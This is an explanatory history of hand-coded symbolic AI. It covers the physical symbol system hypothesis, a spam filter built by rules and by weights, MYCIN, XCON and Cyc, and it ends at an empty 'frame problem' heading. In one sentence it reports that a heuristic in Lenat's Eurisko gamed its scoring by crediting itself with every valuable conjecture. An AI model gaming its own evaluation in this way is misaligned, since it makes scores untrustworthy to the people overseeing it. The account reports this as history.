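# Good old-fashioned AI versus neural networks: why hand-coded symbolic systems were abandoned and whether they could be revived

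## What hand-coded AI was, and what counts as reviving it

Good old-fashioned AI (GOFAI) is artificial intelligence built from symbols, rules and search procedures that people write by hand. Most work in the field took this form for about three decades from the mid-1950s. Today's leading systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends mainly on large tables of numbers that a training procedure sets from data. Few researchers dispute that hand-coding lost, but they agree much less on why, and the reason affects whether it could be revived. Automating the writing of rules might help if the problem was that people had to write them, but it won't help if explicit rules are the wrong form for knowledge of the world.

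The philosopher John Haugeland coined the name "good old-fashioned AI" (GOFAI) in his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*. He attributed two claims to every GOFAI theory: people deal with things intelligently because they can think about them reasonably, and thinking reasonably amounts to an automatic, internal manipulation of symbols. In a 2006 interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland explained that he called the approach "old-fashioned" because by the mid-1980s it had begun to lose its dominance, and many younger scientists were moving to "connectionist" systems, as neural networks were then called.

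### Symbols, rules and search

Take a small task, deciding whether an email is spam. A hand-written program for it might consist of three production rules ("if these conditions hold, conclude this"), which the computer tries in order until one applies:

1. If the sender is in the address book, the message is not spam.
2. If the text contains the word "click", the message is spam.
3. If the subject line is all in capitals, the message is spam.

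Anything else goes to the inbox. The address book is a list of facts, and the facts and rules together form a small knowledge base. A separate piece of code applies the rules and contains nothing about email. Anyone who wonders why a message landed in the spam folder can find the rule responsible and change it.

Newell and Simon (1975), who built some of the earliest AI programs, described what such a program is made of in their lecture *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, published in 1976. They define a symbol as a physical pattern that can occur as part of a larger structure, called an expression. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. An address-book entry for Ann designates Ann in this rather thin sense, because the program's behaviour depends on whether a message comes from her. Some expressions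 designate processes, and the system interprets these expressions by carrying out the processes. A physical symbol system is a machine that holds a changing collection of expressions, together with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them.

Newell and Simon then stated the physical symbol system hypothesis, which is that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" meant that any generally intelligent system will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and "sufficient" meant that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. They offered this as an empirical claim that could be false, comparing its status to that of the germ theory of disease. Their evidence was twenty years of working programs, the success of symbolic models in explaining how people solve problems, and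 the absence of any specific rival theory.

The sufficiency half is weaker than it sounds, because it requires only that some arrangement of symbols would produce general intelligence, not that people could find that arrangement or feasibly write it down. A computer running a neural network also stores and rewrites expressions, so a generally intelligent network would arguably confirm sufficiency. The necessity half is riskier. Newell and Simon explicitly made a claim about architecture, beyond the familiar point that a universal computer can carry out any computation someone can specify, so a generally intelligent network with nothing inside it resembling stable symbols that designate things would count against them.

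Their second hypothesis was that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search. Stating a problem means supplying a test for solutions and a way to generate candidates, and the problem is solved when a candidate passes the test. Chess has a test, checkmate, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves. With about thirty legal moves in each position, looking four moves ahead (two for each side) means considering about 810,000 lines of play. So a chess program generates alternatives, scores the resulting positions with an approximate formula called an evaluation function, and keeps the best. "Heuristic" refers to the rules of thumb that make good candidates likely to come up early. The three spam rules need almost no search, but a program with thousands of rules, where the conclusion of one is a condition of another, has to search for a chain that leads from the facts to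 an answer.

### The same task with weights

The spam filter can also consist of numbers. Let x₁ be the number of times "click" occurs in a message. Let x₂ be 1 if the subject line is in capitals and 0 if not, and let x₃ be 1 if the sender is in the address book and 0 if not. The filter multiplies each input by a weight, which may be negative, and adds a further number, the bias b:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

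The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1, and the filter treats anything above 0.5 as spam. A procedure called gradient descent, rather than a person, sets the weights, using examples that people have already labelled. *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) works through a single step of gradient descent for film reviews, and the same arithmetic applies to spam.

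Start with every weight at zero. The first training message is spam, so the right answer is 1. It contains "click" three times, has a subject line in capitals and comes from a stranger. The filter's output is σ(0) = 0.5. A loss function measures how bad that is, here as minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, which comes to 0.69. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and for this kind of filter it has a simple form: the output minus the right answer, times the input. Each weight then moves a small distance against its slope. With a step size (the "learning rate") of 0.1, the update looks like this:

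| | Input | Old weight | Slope | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "click" count | 3 | 0 | −1.5 | 0.15 |
| Capitals in subject | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.05 |
| Sender in address book | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.05 |

For the same message, z is now 0.55, the probability of spam is 0.63, and the loss has fallen to 0.46. Suppose the next message is an innocent one from a friend and contains one "click". The output is 0.55, which is too high, so the update lowers the "click" weight to 0.095 and the address-book weight to −0.055. After thousands of messages, the weights will probably sort mail much as the three rules do. One difference is that the evidence adds up, so a message from a friend's hijacked account with "click" in every line can end up in the spam folder even though nobody wrote an exception to rule 1.

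Jurafsky and Martin describe a neural network as many of these units stacked in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as the inputs of the next. A person chose what the three-input filter counted, but training a network with several layers also sets the intermediate features, so the network can take raw words or pixels as input. One drawback is that gradient descent can get stuck in a multi-layer network, whereas for a single unit the loss has only one minimum and gradient descent is guaranteed to reach it. Another is that individual weights need not correspond to reasons a person could identify.

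The programmer Paul Graham tried both hand-written rules and word statistics to filter his own mail. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) reports that a one-line rule looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail. He then spent about six months writing rules for other features, but the last few per cent of spam became very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate messages. So he switched to counting how often each word occurred in about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages, and combining the resulting probabilities. The new filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000, with no false positives. It also picked up evidence he had not thought of, such as "ff0000", the web code for bright red, which was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. The filter was not a neural network and did not use gradient descent, the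 figures come from one man's inbox, and Graham still tuned several constants by hand. But much larger systems of hand-written rules also made fast early progress and then stalled.

### Two approaches of about the same age

Neural networks are at least as old an idea as symbolic AI. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background to that year's physics prize, traces them to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled a neuron as a weighted sum of on-or-off signals. That was thirteen years before the Dartmouth workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. By 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had the perceptron, a machine in which 400 light sensors fed about 1,000 artificial neurons, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Rosenblatt was already making the argument that later prevailed. According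 to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, he thought intelligent behaviour would be hard to formalise, so researchers should automate the learning instead.

For decades only a minority of researchers bet on neural networks, and the symbolic camp "mocked and ostracized" them, according to *Neurons spike back*, by Cardon, Cointet and Mazières. When Newell and Simon discussed competing theories of intelligence in 1975, they named behaviourism and Gestalt psychology as the rivals. Prejudice was only part of the reason for this neglect. In *Why GOFAI failed*, the machine-learning blogger Beren (2023) points out that computing in the 1980s was so expensive that human labour was cheaper, and that attempts to train networks with many layers often failed. Hand-built systems were usually better at the tasks of the day.

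### Form and origin

Arguments about GOFAI tend to treat two separate questions as one. The first is about form, whether the behaviour comes from readable instructions or from weights. The second is about origin, whether a person or an automatic procedure produced the system. The answers can combine in four ways, and the spam task has an example of each.

| | A person wrote it | An automatic procedure produced it |
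|---|---|---|
| Explicit program | The three spam rules | A decision tree: an algorithm goes through labelled messages and outputs "if 'click' occurs and the sender is unknown, then spam" |
| Weights | A points table that a programmer makes up, with +2 for "click" and −3 for a known sender; the traditional chess values of 1 for a pawn and 9 for a queen | The trained filter above; any modern language model |

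Real systems often mix hand-coded and learned parts. Arthur Samuel's 1950s checkers program had a hand-written search and hand-picked features, such as the number of kings and control of the centre. It learned the features' weights by replaying master games and adjusting the weights until it predicted the good moves. John McCarthy, who named the field, used the program to argue that the form of a program's knowledge matters in his draft *Review of John Haugland's Artificial Intelligence* (1987). In checkers, one king can pin two enemy pieces against the edge of the board. The damage may come thirty moves later, too late for the search to find, and no adjustment of the existing weights can represent this tactic. A person can learn it from one sentence in a book. McCarthy wanted programs that could take such advice from someone who didn't know their internals, and called the alternative "education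 by brain surgery". This was a strong argument for explicit knowledge in 1987. It is weaker now that language models accept advice in ordinary sentences, though the advice lasts only as long as it stays in the model's input.

### Whether chess search and compilers count

Boden's 2014 handbook chapter uses GOFAI as a label for classical, symbolic AI. Other definitions are more specific, and they differ on whether to include expert systems, commercial programs that encode a specialist's rules. Haugeland's book was about a theory of the human mind, so it left out expert systems, which were not presented as models of human psychology. McCarthy's review lists this among the book's mistakes, because McCarthy saw AI as a branch of computer science concerned with how machines can achieve goals. Beren defines GOFAI by its origin, as anything that relies on human labour where it could rely on machine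 optimisation, which makes expert systems the clearest case.

Chess search is hard to classify under several of these definitions. Newell and Simon treated it as a model example of a symbol system at work. Haugeland called chess "not an interpreted system", a phrase that McCarthy's notes single out, because the pieces stand for nothing outside the game. If GOFAI means reasoning about the world with symbols that refer to it, chess barely qualifies. Kehrenberg, in a co-written forum post, similarly counts game search as real progress that bypasses the hard part, which is getting a symbolic model of the world in the first place. A definition based on who does the work doesn't settle the question either, because people write the search procedure but the machine does nearly all the work of choosing a move.

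Compilers, the programs that translate programmers' code into machine instructions, are hard to classify. Like expert systems, they are written by hand and manipulate symbols according to rules, and many of them search among alternative translations. Some people conclude that GOFAI never died and only became specialised, in compilers, compression and control software. Others reply that a compiler contains no knowledge of the world and was never a step towards general intelligence, which was GOFAI's whole aim. The dispute is partly about credit, because people tend to stop calling a technique AI once it works reliably, so many of GOFAI's successes are no longer called AI even though its failures still are.

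Classifying systems by their method settles most of these cases. Hand-written chess search is GOFAI. Compilers use the same method outside AI, and their success is good evidence that hand-written symbol processing works when someone can state exactly what the output should be. Nobody can do that for face recognition, so compilers are very little evidence about whether the method would work there.

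### Five senses of "revival"

People who talk about reviving GOFAI may have any of five projects in mind:

1. People write the rules again, with better languages and tools.
2. AI systems write them. A coding agent, a language model that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps, can produce an explicit program that then runs without the model.
3. Search finds them. In program synthesis, a procedure tries out candidate programs against examples or a specification and keeps one that fits, which is Newell and Simon's generate-and-test applied to programs themselves.
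4. Researchers recover them from trained networks, by working out what computation the weights perform and writing it down as code.
5. Engineers join them to networks in a hybrid, or "neurosymbolic", system. IEEE Spectrum gives the example of OpenAI's robotic hand, which solved a Rubik's cube with neural networks and symbolic AI together.

Which of these projects look promising depends on why GOFAI failed. Beren thinks it failed because computing power kept getting cheaper while human labor did not, an argument close to what the field calls the bitter lesson. That argument alone counts against having people write rules again, but not against the other projects. But Beren also thinks that data from the natural world contain an apparently endless tail of rare complications. A machine writing the rules would have to handle those complications too, and put all of them into readable code.

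Haugeland blamed the form. In the interview with Pagondiotis, he used Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's 1960 example of translating "The box was in the pen" into a language with separate words for a playpen and a fountain pen. A program needs to store the sizes of boxes and pens and determine that size, out of everything in its knowledge base, is what matters. It can't try every combination of facts, because the number of combinations grows too fast. Context makes the problem harder. If the previous sentence was "They never found the microfilm", the box may be tiny and the pen a fountain pen after all. Haugeland called a generation of work on this problem of relevance "never better than dismal", though he knew of no proof that the problem was unsolvable in principle. He thought the neglect of perception and bodily skill was even more damaging.

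Language models now routinely handle sentences like Bar-Hillel's using learned weights. No one yet knows if an explicit program, written by a person or a machine, could do the same. GOFAI had its best chance in narrow fields, where human experts had already worked out which facts were relevant.

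## Expert systems: MYCIN and XCON

An expert system uses specialists' rules to do part of their job. Its inference engine is the code that decides which rule to apply next. Two of the best-known systems applied their rules in opposite directions. MYCIN, a medical program from Stanford University, worked backwards from a question to the facts needed to answer it. R1, which Digital Equipment Corporation renamed XCON, started with the facts and worked forwards to conclusions.

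### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and later for meningitis, often before a laboratory had identified the bacterium. It had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) gives a typical rule: if a bacterium is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), is rod-shaped and grows in air, there is strong evidence, rated 0.8, that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

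A consultation began with a single "goal rule": if some organism requires treatment, list the drugs that might work and choose the best. The engine then went through steps like these:

1. To find out whether any organism requires treatment, it looks up the rules that draw conclusions about this. One of them applies to organisms associated with significant disease.
2. That rule depends on whether the organism is significant, so the engine looks up the rules about significance. According to one of these, an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant.
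3. No rule draws conclusions about where a sample came from, so the program asks the doctor.
4. The answer settles the condition in step 2, then the one in step 1, and the engine moves on to the next condition.

This method, called backward chaining, keeps the questions relevant because the engine drops a rule as soon as one condition fails, without asking about the rest. It also lets the program explain its questions. When a doctor typed WHY, the program cited the rules that had led to the question.

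Nobody wrote the chain of steps in advance. When someone added a rule, the program filed it under the quantity it could be used to infer, and the engine could use it from then on. This appealed to the builders because experts could supply knowledge one rule at a time, without thinking about all the other rules.

### Certainty factors and what they assume

Most medical findings only suggest a diagnosis, so MYCIN attached a certainty factor (CF) to its rules and facts. CFs range from −1 (definitely false) to +1 (definitely true). Suppose the doctor is certain that the bacterium is gram-negative (1.0), fairly confident that it is rod-shaped (0.8) and less confident that it grows in air (0.6). The engine multiplies the lowest of these numbers, 0.6, by the rule's own CF of 0.8, which gives the conclusion a CF of 0.48.

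Often two rules support the same conclusion. If one gives a CF of 0.6 that the organism is a streptococcus and another gives 0.5, MYCIN combines them like this:

CF = CF₁ + CF₂(1 − CF₁) = 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8

The second rule, with a CF of 0.5, closes half of the remaining gap to certainty, raising the CF from 0.6 to 0.8. MYCIN's designers had intended certainty factors as an alternative to probability theory, but Heckerman shows in *The Certainty-Factor Model* that the formula for combining them follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, under one extra assumption. For positive evidence, CF = (λ − 1)/λ, where the likelihood ratio λ is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. CFs of 0.6 and 0.5 correspond to ratios of 2.5 and 2, and their product, 5, converts back to a CF of 0.8.

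Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Heckerman illustrates how this can fail with news of the Chernobyl disaster. Suppose radio, television and a newspaper all report thousands of deaths, and each report has a CF of 0.5 on its own. The formula gives 0.875 for the three together, even if all three relied on the same telephone interview. Symptoms of one disease also tend to overlap as evidence.

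Adams (1976) showed in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* that certainty factors can also rank hypotheses in the wrong order. If evidence raises one hypothesis from a probability of 0.8 to 0.9 and another from 0.2 to 0.8, the first is still more probable. But its certainty factor is 0.5 and the other's is 0.75, because certainty factors measure the change in belief.

These flaws did surprisingly little damage in MYCIN. Adams thought this was because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes a 1979 experiment in which two members of the project, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper, tested how much the exact numbers mattered. They rounded every rule's CF to a coarser scale and reran ten meningitis cases. With only four possible values (0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1), the list of suspected organisms changed in five cases, but the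 recommended treatment changed in only one. A single antibiotic works against many organisms, so MYCIN could recommend the right drug even when it misidentified the bacterium, a margin for error that few other fields offer.

More seriously, this undermined the idea that experts could add rules one at a time. Heckerman illustrates the problem with a homeowner, Mr. Holmes, whose program contains two sensible rules: an alarm is strong evidence of a burglary, and an earthquake is strong evidence that the alarm has gone off. When the radio reports an earthquake, the engine chains the rules and assigns burglary a certainty of about 0.94. A person would draw the opposite conclusion, since the earthquake explains the alarm. A third rule could count an earthquake as evidence against burglary, but it would also apply when nobody has heard an alarm, and in that case an earthquake should make no difference.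 To get every case right, the programmer needs a rule for each combination of observations, and each new yes-or-no observation doubles the number of combinations.

Heckerman and Horvitz conclude in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* that uncertain rules are modular in their syntax but rarely in their meaning. Some of MYCIN's builders had suspected this. In a 1976 email, Jan Aikins wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without harming the performance of the existing ones.

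### The test against physicians

MYCIN nevertheless did well in a careful test. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) used ten difficult meningitis cases that a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods had picked from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatments the patients had actually received made a tenth set. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer.

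| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to a majority of raters (out of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Average of five Stanford specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

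MYCIN beat the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, which is better evidence that it was as good as the specialists than that it was superior to them. The raters also disagreed considerably. In one of the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, four raters had chosen the same drug as MYCIN and the other four wanted a second drug as well. The sample of ten cases was small, and Victor Yu, the first author, had developed the meningitis rules. But the blinding makes bias in the ratings unlikely, and the study was a fair test of the task MYCIN was designed for, choosing drugs from a summary that someone else had prepared.

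No hospital ever used MYCIN routinely. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, written by MYCIN's builders, explains why. Most doctors were satisfied with how they chose antibiotics and felt no need for advice. When the computer was busy, the program paused for a long time between questions, and a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. To answer many of the questions, doctors had to retype laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. They also couldn't enter an important fact until the program asked about it. Work on the rules stopped in late 1978, as the project's medical experts were leaving Stanford. Within five years a new generation of antibiotics had made the knowledge base badly out of date.

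Most of these obstacles had little to do with the quality of the rules, and the same group overcame several of them in its next system, ONCOCIN, which helped doctors manage chemotherapy. ONCOCIN went into limited use at Stanford's cancer clinic in May 1981. It took a doctor five to seven minutes to use and replaced a paper form that doctors already had to fill in. The group had also chosen an easier field, because the hospital's written treatment protocols already contained most of the rules.

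### XCON: rules that had to keep up with a product line

Digital sold computers with so many options that most orders were one of a kind. Before assembly, someone had to check that each order was complete and work out where its 90 or so components would go. The company had tried and failed several times to automate this with conventional programs. In December 1978 it turned to John McDermott and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. McDermott describes their program in *The Formative Years* (1981).

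R1 used forward chaining. A "working memory" held descriptions of the components and of the configuration so far. On each cycle the engine found every rule whose conditions matched the working memory, picked one and carried it out. This changed the memory, so different rules matched on the next cycle. One rule made the program start checking for panel space if it was placing modules, the next module was a certain kind of terminal interface, and a suitable rack had enough free slots. A typical order took about 1,000 cycles.

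R1's rules contained enough knowledge to choose correctly at each step, so the program almost never had to search or undo anything. McDermott had expected it to work by generate-and-test, with some rules proposing placements and others accepting or rejecting them. Relying on rules instead of search made R1 fast to develop, and the prototype took about three person-months, but it also meant that every unusual situation needed its own rule.

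McDermott gives rule counts up to 1980. Polit, in *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside Digital, and Wright (1993) supply the later ones.

| Date | Number of rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype that could configure simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Experts had reviewed its mistakes for five months |
| June 1980 | 500 | Complete rewrite |
| December 1980 | 850 | New functions and corrections from the factories |
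| About 1984 | 2,500 | Covered all VAX-11 computers made in the United States |
| Late 1980s | About 6,000, by some estimates | Production system |

The jump from 250 to 750 rules surprised McDermott because the prototype could already do the basic task. Special situations required twice as much knowledge as the task itself. The count fell to 500 after a cleanup of rules that had built up piecemeal. About 100 did nothing useful, and a single general rule could replace many others. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge bit by bit was unavoidable in such a field but would tend to make the knowledge base convoluted, so people would have to rewrite it more than once.

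In tests at the end of 1979, six experts checked R1's output for 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all but two of them at a level of detail that human configurers didn't normally work out. Digital expected the program to get at least 90% of orders right soon, but from May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The causes fell fairly evenly into five groups, and three of them (errors in the component database, typing errors and false alarms) had nothing to do with the rules, so wrong or missing rules caused problems in perhaps one order in six. As McDermott put it, R1 was still "a very inexperienced configurer", because the 50 test orders were a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

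XCON's performance improved. The university lecture notes *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* report that it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with an accuracy of 95–98% and savings of $25 million a year. These figures are second-hand and the savings are an estimate, but Digital's willingness to keep paying for the system suggests it was worth a lot.

XCON was also expensive to maintain. In 1980 Digital set up a group of 12 people to run it: a manager, five programmers to maintain the rules, three people to collect component data and three to fit the program into the company's procedures. According to Polit, the group needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over. Later recruits went through a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Wright cites Digital's own estimate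 that 40–50% of the product knowledge in the rules changed every year.

Much of that change came from the products. Any configuration program, whatever its form, would have needed new information when Digital brought out a new disk drive. The additional cost of rules came from their effects on one another. R1's engine preferred the more specific of two matching rules, which was a convenient way to handle exceptions. Here is an invented example of how it can go wrong:

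- Rule A: if a disk drive has no cable, add a short cable.
- Rule B: if a disk drive has a short cable, mount it in the main cabinet.
- Rule C, added later: if a disk drive is the new model and has no cable, add a long cable.

Rule C is correct, and rules A and B worked for years. But the new drive gets a long cable, so rule B never applies to it and the drive isn't assigned a place in the cabinet. Whoever wrote rule B used "has a short cable" to mean "is ready to mount", which was safe as long as every drive had a short cable. The person adding rule C would have to know that. This takes a minute to spot with three rules, but with 6,000 nobody can check every possible interaction by reading.

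McDermott found in 1980 that adding two large new functions to XCON required almost no change to the existing rules. But the system became harder to maintain as it grew and its staff changed, and Digital eventually designed a new rule language, RIME, largely to make maintenance easier.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Turning expertise into rules was slow and expensive, a problem the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum called the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck". *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* also credits him with the term "knowledge engineering" for the work of turning what an expert knows into a program's knowledge base. The slow part of that work was finding out what the rules should be, not typing them in, because experts know a great deal that they can't list on request.

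McDermott's method shows why this took so long. He gave R1 some orders, showed the results to experts and asked what was wrong. Each mistake reminded an expert of something nobody had mentioned, and each conversation produced several new rules. For two subtasks the experts "swore (falsely, it turned out)" that they had told him everything. When experts recalled something only after seeing a mistake, McDermott couldn't add it until R1 made that mistake, and rare situations took a long time to come up.

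The format of the rules added to the difficulty. MYCIN's rules run from symptom to disease, but Heckerman points out that doctors are more comfortable judging how often a disease causes a symptom. That frequency is fairly stable for a given disease, whereas the likelihood of the disease given the symptom also depends on how common other diseases are. Experts also disagreed with each other. Aikins relayed a Stanford professor's warning that even if the university's specialists agreed on the right certainty factors, those on the East Coast probably wouldn't.

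Later AI systems that write rules could do much of the work of coding and checking them. They would still need a source for the knowledge that experts leave out, such as records of past cases, and writing rules from such records starts to resemble learning from data.

### Brittleness at the edge of a domain

Expert systems were also brittle. They performed well on the cases their developers had in mind but could fail badly just outside them, without any sign of error. R1 initially assumed that every customer's room was long enough to lay out the cabinets in a straight line, so it couldn't work out the exact length of some cables. It also automatically added missing parts to incomplete orders, which was one of the main reasons for building it, but the factory's practice was to assemble what it could and ask the customer about the rest.

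In 1975, MYCIN described each case with a fixed set of 65 clinical quantities. Shortliffe called it "a dubious assumption" that these quantities covered everything medically relevant. If a patient had a decisive feature outside the set, the doctor could not enter it, and the rules would run as usual without it.

An expert who meets an unfamiliar case can fall back on general understanding, such as how an infection spreads or what a cable is for, but most expert systems could not. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik explain in *Expert Systems* (1986) that practical systems mostly relied on ready-made problem-solving tactics, because programs that reasoned from first principles were too slow for large real-world tasks. One response was the Cyc project, which set out in 1984 to write down the missing general knowledge.

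### The crash and what survived it

Expert systems became fashionable around 1982. XCON had shown that they could be profitable, Japan had put AI at the centre of a national computing programme, and American companies started projects of their own. Software Memories' *AI memories*, an industry recollection, lists four leading start-ups: Teknowledge, Intellicorp, Inference Corporation and Carnegie Group. By the same account, only a few expert systems ever had thousands of rules. Many never reached daily use. Even at the height of the boom, Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, called their program one of "a very few" rule-based expert systems ever to become operational, though they had an interest in making their achievement look rare.

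The market for expert systems collapsed in the late 1980s. IEEE Spectrum attributes this to their reliance on specialised machines, which couldn't compete with cheap desktop computers. That helps explain why suppliers failed so suddenly, but it can't be the whole explanation, because XCON ran on Digital's ordinary computers and companies could in principle have moved their other systems to cheaper machines too. Many customers had probably also found, as Digital had, that expert systems were expensive to maintain, but had no application valuable enough to justify the expense. There is little direct evidence on how much each cause contributed.

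The technique survived. MYCIN's builders had removed the medical rules and released the remaining engine as EMYCIN, a "shell" that others could fill with rules for their own fields. In a later commentary on MYCIN, Wyatt credited it with encouraging widespread experiments and "a thriving commercial sector", and considered rule-based systems still influential despite their drawbacks. OPS, the language R1 was written in, also had successors. Companies use business-rule engines such as Drools for tasks like checking loan applications and insurance claims. These engines match rules to facts with methods descended from the work of Charles Forgy, the main designer of OPS.

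These applications largely avoid the acquisition bottleneck. A bank makes its own lending rules, so a programmer can get most of them from a document, but nobody had written such a document for diagnosing meningitis.

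## Cyc: forty years of writing down common sense

Nobody had written down common sense when the computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to do so in 1984, one fact at a time, in formal logic. His project, Cyc (from "encyclopedia"), lasted about forty years and was probably the largest attempt to reach general intelligence by hand-coding. Lenat chose this laborious method after two of his programs, which were meant to make discoveries on their own, had stalled.

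### Eurisko runs out of ideas

AM, Lenat's doctoral project of 1976, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics for combining and judging them. It came up with prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, but its later results declined into trivial arithmetic. *Cyc* (Liu, 2025) recounts that Lenat decided each heuristic could lead to only a limited number of discoveries, and AM couldn't invent new heuristics. So he wrote Eurisko, a program that could invent them.

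In July 1981 Lenat used Eurisko to enter a tournament of the war game Traveller, in which players design a fleet of starships on a fixed budget. Most entrants built about 20 large ships. Eurisko simulated battles and arrived at a fleet of 96, mostly slow, heavily armoured ships with many small missiles. Most opponents resigned within a round or two, and Lenat won. He won again in 1982 under revised rules. But he gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, because every morning he had deleted the program's bad heuristics and added better ones. Some of the bad ones were hard to spot, such as one that reached nearly the maximum score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of every valuable conjecture.

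Eurisko eventually stalled too. Lenat concluded that people avoid stalling because they can draw analogies from an enormous amount of everyday knowledge, and that a program would need the same knowledge.

### The diagnosis and the plan

Lenat thought expert systems were brittle for the same reason. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) describes the general knowledge that people use when their expertise runs out. Some of it is in encyclopedias, and some is common sense that encyclopedia writers assume readers already have. People also draw analogies from remote fields. A stumped doctor, for example, might think of an infection as an invading army and try to contain it. Lenat liked to tell how a medical program had diagnosed his rusty car with measles. *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006) gives an example of the sort of fact such a program lacks: "Inanimate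 objects don't get diseases".

Lenat and his co-authors expected the same store of knowledge to ease the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, because the more it contained, the more often someone could add a fact by copying and editing a similar entry. For example, if the knowledge base already linked medicine to warfare and had a rule about using infiltrators, the program could suggest a medical counterpart to that rule and fill in most of it.

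Lenat compared this to priming a pump. People would enter knowledge by hand until the program could read English, first with some help and then without it. Once it had read what people had written, it would run its own experiments. The 1985 plan was to encode 400 encyclopedia articles by 1988 and 30,000 by 1993, which the team thought would take 150 person-years. According to a magazine profile excerpted in Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable*, Lenat estimated that the whole project would take twenty years and tens of millions of dollars, and put its chances of success at between 10 and 20 per cent.

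The team soon realised that it was encoding the wrong things. To understand the encyclopedia, a program needs the knowledge that the encyclopedia leaves out. Lenat (1995) gives examples: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table.

To find such facts, the staff searched random pieces of text for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of a horse led into a barn "while its head was still wet". The reader knows whose head it is because horses have heads and barns don't. A staff member would write this down, generalise it to "animals have heads", then record that an animal has one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it.

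### An inference in CycL

Cyc's language, CycL, is a formal logic with a bracketed notation. Here is a slightly simplified version of "people love their children":

```
(implies
  (and (isa ?X Person) (parent ?X ?Y))
  (loves ?X ?Y))
```

The terms with question marks are variables, so the rule applies to any person X who is the parent of any Y. Lenat and Marcus use it to answer a question. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The reasoning goes like this:

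1. A daughter is one's child and people love their children, so the person loves the daughter.
2. Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
3. Someone who sees an event knows who did what, so the person knows about the accomplishment.
4. Learning that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
5. When something makes you happy, you smile.

Formally, the program assumes that the person is not smiling and derives a contradiction. The steps also serve as the explanation if a user asks why.

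CycL treats the daughter's walking as a separate object, with a performer and a type of action, so that programmers can attach any number of further facts to it. A relation "gave" with places only for John, Mary and a book would have nowhere to put "last August" or "in the library".

Almost all of these rules have exceptions. David Auerbach, quoted in Afflictor's *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut*, complained that even "Cats have four legs" needed so many qualifications that the programming burden snowballed. CycL reduces this burden by treating most rules as true by default, so a programmer can add an exception without changing the rule. When rules conflict, Cyc collects the arguments for and against each answer and generally prefers the more specific ones. For example, most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but if most residents of Vitoria speak Basque and Fred lives there,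 Cyc concludes that he probably speaks Basque. Cyc's developers had tried certainty factors, the method used in MYCIN, but dropped them by about 1989.

Other conflicts arise because a statement is true in one setting and false in another. Cyc divides its knowledge into "microtheories", each with its own background assumptions. Asked to name a Jedi, Cyc can give several in the Star Wars microtheory and none in the real-world one. In a microtheory for 2023, programmers also don't have to start every statement with "In 2023". By that year Cyc had about 10,000 named microtheories. But dividing up the knowledge made more work. A 2010 study that Liu quotes found that a trained specialist could easily need several minutes to choose the right microtheory for a new fact.

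### The frame problem

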